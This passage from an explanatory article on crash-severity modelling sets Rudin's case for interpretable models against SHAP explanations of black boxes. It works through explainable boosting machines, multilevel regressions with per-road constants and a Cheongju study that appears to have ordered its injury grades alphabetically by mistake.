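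Rudin also distrusts explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If it does not match everywhere, it is wrong for some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Opaque scores are also hard to combine with facts the model lacks, and they make input errors easier to miss. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

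The second objection applies only partly to SHAP, because its shares add up to the prediction. But the shares leave out a lot, including whether a small increase in speed would raise or lower the prediction.

A common reply to Rudin is that a model with a simple formula can still be hard to read. Castellani and colleagues, for example, used SHAP to summarise a ridge regression with a column for every category. Another is that an analyst who fits only a simple model can't know what it misses. Fitting a flexible model shows how much accuracy is available, and the analyst can then look for the curve or interaction responsible for any gain and add it to the regression. Rudin's argument is also weaker for crash narratives and photographs, because a single word or pixel means little alone.

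Most rankings of crash risk factors don't decide anything about a particular person, but some proposed uses of crash-severity models would. Le suggests connecting the British model to traffic management centres, where a high predicted risk would trigger an alert and help to coordinate emergency services. For such a high-stakes decision, 28 extra pairs in 1,000 seems a small gain from using a model that dispatchers can't check.

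### Explainable boosting machines

An analyst who follows Rudin does not have to go back to straight lines. The explainable boosting machine, part of a software package described in *InterpretML* (2019), has this form for a yes-or-no outcome:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few pair terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Where a regression has one coefficient per feature, this model has a whole curve, and the software learns its shape from the data:

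1. It fits a very small tree to the first feature alone and keeps only a small fraction of the result. It then fits another to the second feature, using the error that remains, and so on through the list.
2. It repeats this cycle many times. Because each step is small, overlapping features tend to share the credit.
3. It adds up all the trees for each feature, which gives one curve that it can store as a lookup table.
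4. It ranks the pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each explains, and adds the best few as two-way tables.

The two-tree model of speed and seat belts can be written exactly in this form. For the rural county, the constant is −4.35, and belt use adds −0.15 for a belted driver and +1.36 for an unbelted one. The other two pieces are:

| Speed | Speed curve | Pair term, belted | Pair term, unbelted |
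|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | −0.46 | +0.11 | −1.00 |
| 40 mph | −0.39 | +0.04 | −0.37 |
| 60 mph | +0.42 | −0.07 | +0.62 |

For an unbelted driver at 60 mph, the log-odds are −4.35 + 0.42 + 1.36 + 0.62 = −1.95, the same as from the two trees. These numbers are the whole model, so the analyst doesn't need a separate explanation. The split between the speed curve and the pair term is still a convention, because an analyst could move 0.1 from one to the other without changing any prediction. The table follows the usual rule that each term averages zero over the background crashes, so the curves would look different for the town.

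*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the accuracy of explainable boosting machines as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests. A crash study, *Explainable Boosting Machine* (2023), tested this on 8,102 crashes in New Jersey work zones, about a fifth of which caused injury or death. The researchers set aside 30 percent of the crashes for testing and resampled only the rest. Their main measure was the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of damage-only crashes classified correctly.

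Without resampling, the explainable boosting machine had a G-mean of 0.26, meaning it found only about 7 percent of the injury crashes. The black-box models did slightly worse. With SMOTE, the explainable boosting machine had a G-mean of 0.68, against 0.66 for XGBoost. The test set had only about 450 injury crashes, so the difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance, but the readable model did at least about as well. A variant of SMOTE that creates artificial cases near the boundary between the classes raised its G-mean to 0.75.

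The paper's headline precision of 81 percent and recall of 83 percent are probably averages over both classes, and the many damage-only crashes dominate those averages. If the figures were for the injury crashes alone, the G-mean would be about 0.89.

Readable curves still show only associations in the crash records. An explainable boosting machine trained on data that omit driver temperament would overstate the benefit of seat belts as much as SHAP does.

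### Giving each road its own constant

Another way to improve a regression is to let it know that crashes come in groups. Two crashes on the same road share its bends, traffic, policing and distance from a hospital, and a single-level regression ignores whatever the columns leave out. A multilevel logistic regression adds a constant for each road:

log-odds for crash i on road j = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + uⱼ

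The model treats the road constants uⱼ as draws from a normal distribution with an average of zero and estimates the distribution's variance. This pulls the constant of a road with few crashes towards zero, while the constant of a road with many crashes stays close to the value estimated from that road's data alone.

Azhdari and colleagues first fitted the model without any features, to see how much roads differ. The variance of the road constants was 0.8375. In a logistic model, the variation between crashes on the same road has a fixed variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The share of the variation that lies between roads is therefore

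0.8375 / (0.8375 + 3.29) = 20.3%

After they added five features, the constants still ranged from −2.87 to +1.51. Suppose a driver who is over 30 and has no degree crashes in the daytime on good pavement, on a road with average traffic. The model gives a 45 percent probability of injury on a typical road, 79 percent on the worst of the 100 roads and 4 percent on the best. The constants do not explain why the roads differ, but an authority can use them to choose which roads to inspect.

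The road constants also improved the fit far more than extra features did. The regression with five features had a deviance, a measure of misfit, of 20,688. Five more features lowered it by 196, whereas the road constants lowered it by 2,955. Adding the constants halved the coefficient for traffic volume, from −1.13 to −0.56, so the coefficient in the simpler regression probably also reflected other differences between roads.

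The study then let the effects of four features vary by road as well, and calls the variation in the pavement effect its most practically important finding from that model. The evidence for it is thin, because the varying effects added 14 parameters but lowered the deviance by only 8. The AIC, which penalises extra parameters, worsened from 17,747 to 17,767.

The mixed-effects forest reached a ROC-AUC of 0.763 with its road corrections. Azhdari and colleagues scored the readable multilevel regressions only without their road constants, which gave 0.616, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The two models ranked the roads very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89 between their road estimates. The regression would probably also have scored much higher with its constants, so part of the forest's apparent advantage comes from road-specific estimates, which neither model has for a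 road outside the data.

### A regression beside SHAP in Cheongju

Some researchers fit both kinds of model and look for agreement. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying policy-relevant traffic crash risk factors in Cheongju, South Korea*, did this for 19,071 crashes in a mid-sized city. Korean police grade injuries by length of treatment, as "injury" (under five days), "minor" (under three weeks) or "serious" (longer), with death as the fourth grade. The researchers fitted an ordinal logistic regression and calculated marginal effects, then trained four machine-learning models and applied SHAP to the best one, a random forest. The forest classified 69.8 percent of test crashes correctly, slightly below the 70.4 percent or so that always answering "minor" would have achieved.

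| Factor | Regression | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to drive safely | Raises the probability of the two mildest grades | Among the top factors for minor, serious and fatal crashes |
| Type of vehicle | Stands out for serious injuries | Passenger cars are among the top factors for serious injuries |
| Undivided road | Does not stand out | Among the top factors for minor, serious and fatal crashes |

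Lee and colleagues call failure to drive safely the most consistent risk factor, but the two methods agree only that it matters. The regression compares it with crossing the centre line, so a higher probability of the mildest grades means that these crashes tend to be less severe than centre-line crashes. SHAP compares it with the average crash and links it to serious and fatal outcomes. The paper's abstract also says that both methods identified undivided roads, although only SHAP singled them out.

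A study's design can also make its methods agree, as with the Saudi animal crashes. Azim and colleagues, studying crashes into trees, used the SHAP ranking to choose the variables for a logistic regression on the same crashes. Both methods linked not wearing a seat belt to severe outcomes, and unbelted occupants had nearly three times the odds of a severe outcome that belted occupants had.

The Cheongju regression has a further problem, which its simple structure makes visible. In this kind of ordinal model, any factor that raises the probability of the top grade must lower the probability of the bottom one. Yet Lee and colleagues report that traffic violations raise the probability of both the mildest injuries and death, which is impossible if the grades run from mild to fatal. It is possible if the software ordered the grades alphabetically (death, injury, minor, serious), which is the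 default in R, the program the researchers used for their descriptive statistics. In that case, the regression treated death as the mildest outcome, and its marginal effects need recalculating. A similar mistake would be much harder to notice in a random forest, because its results don't have to follow such a rule.
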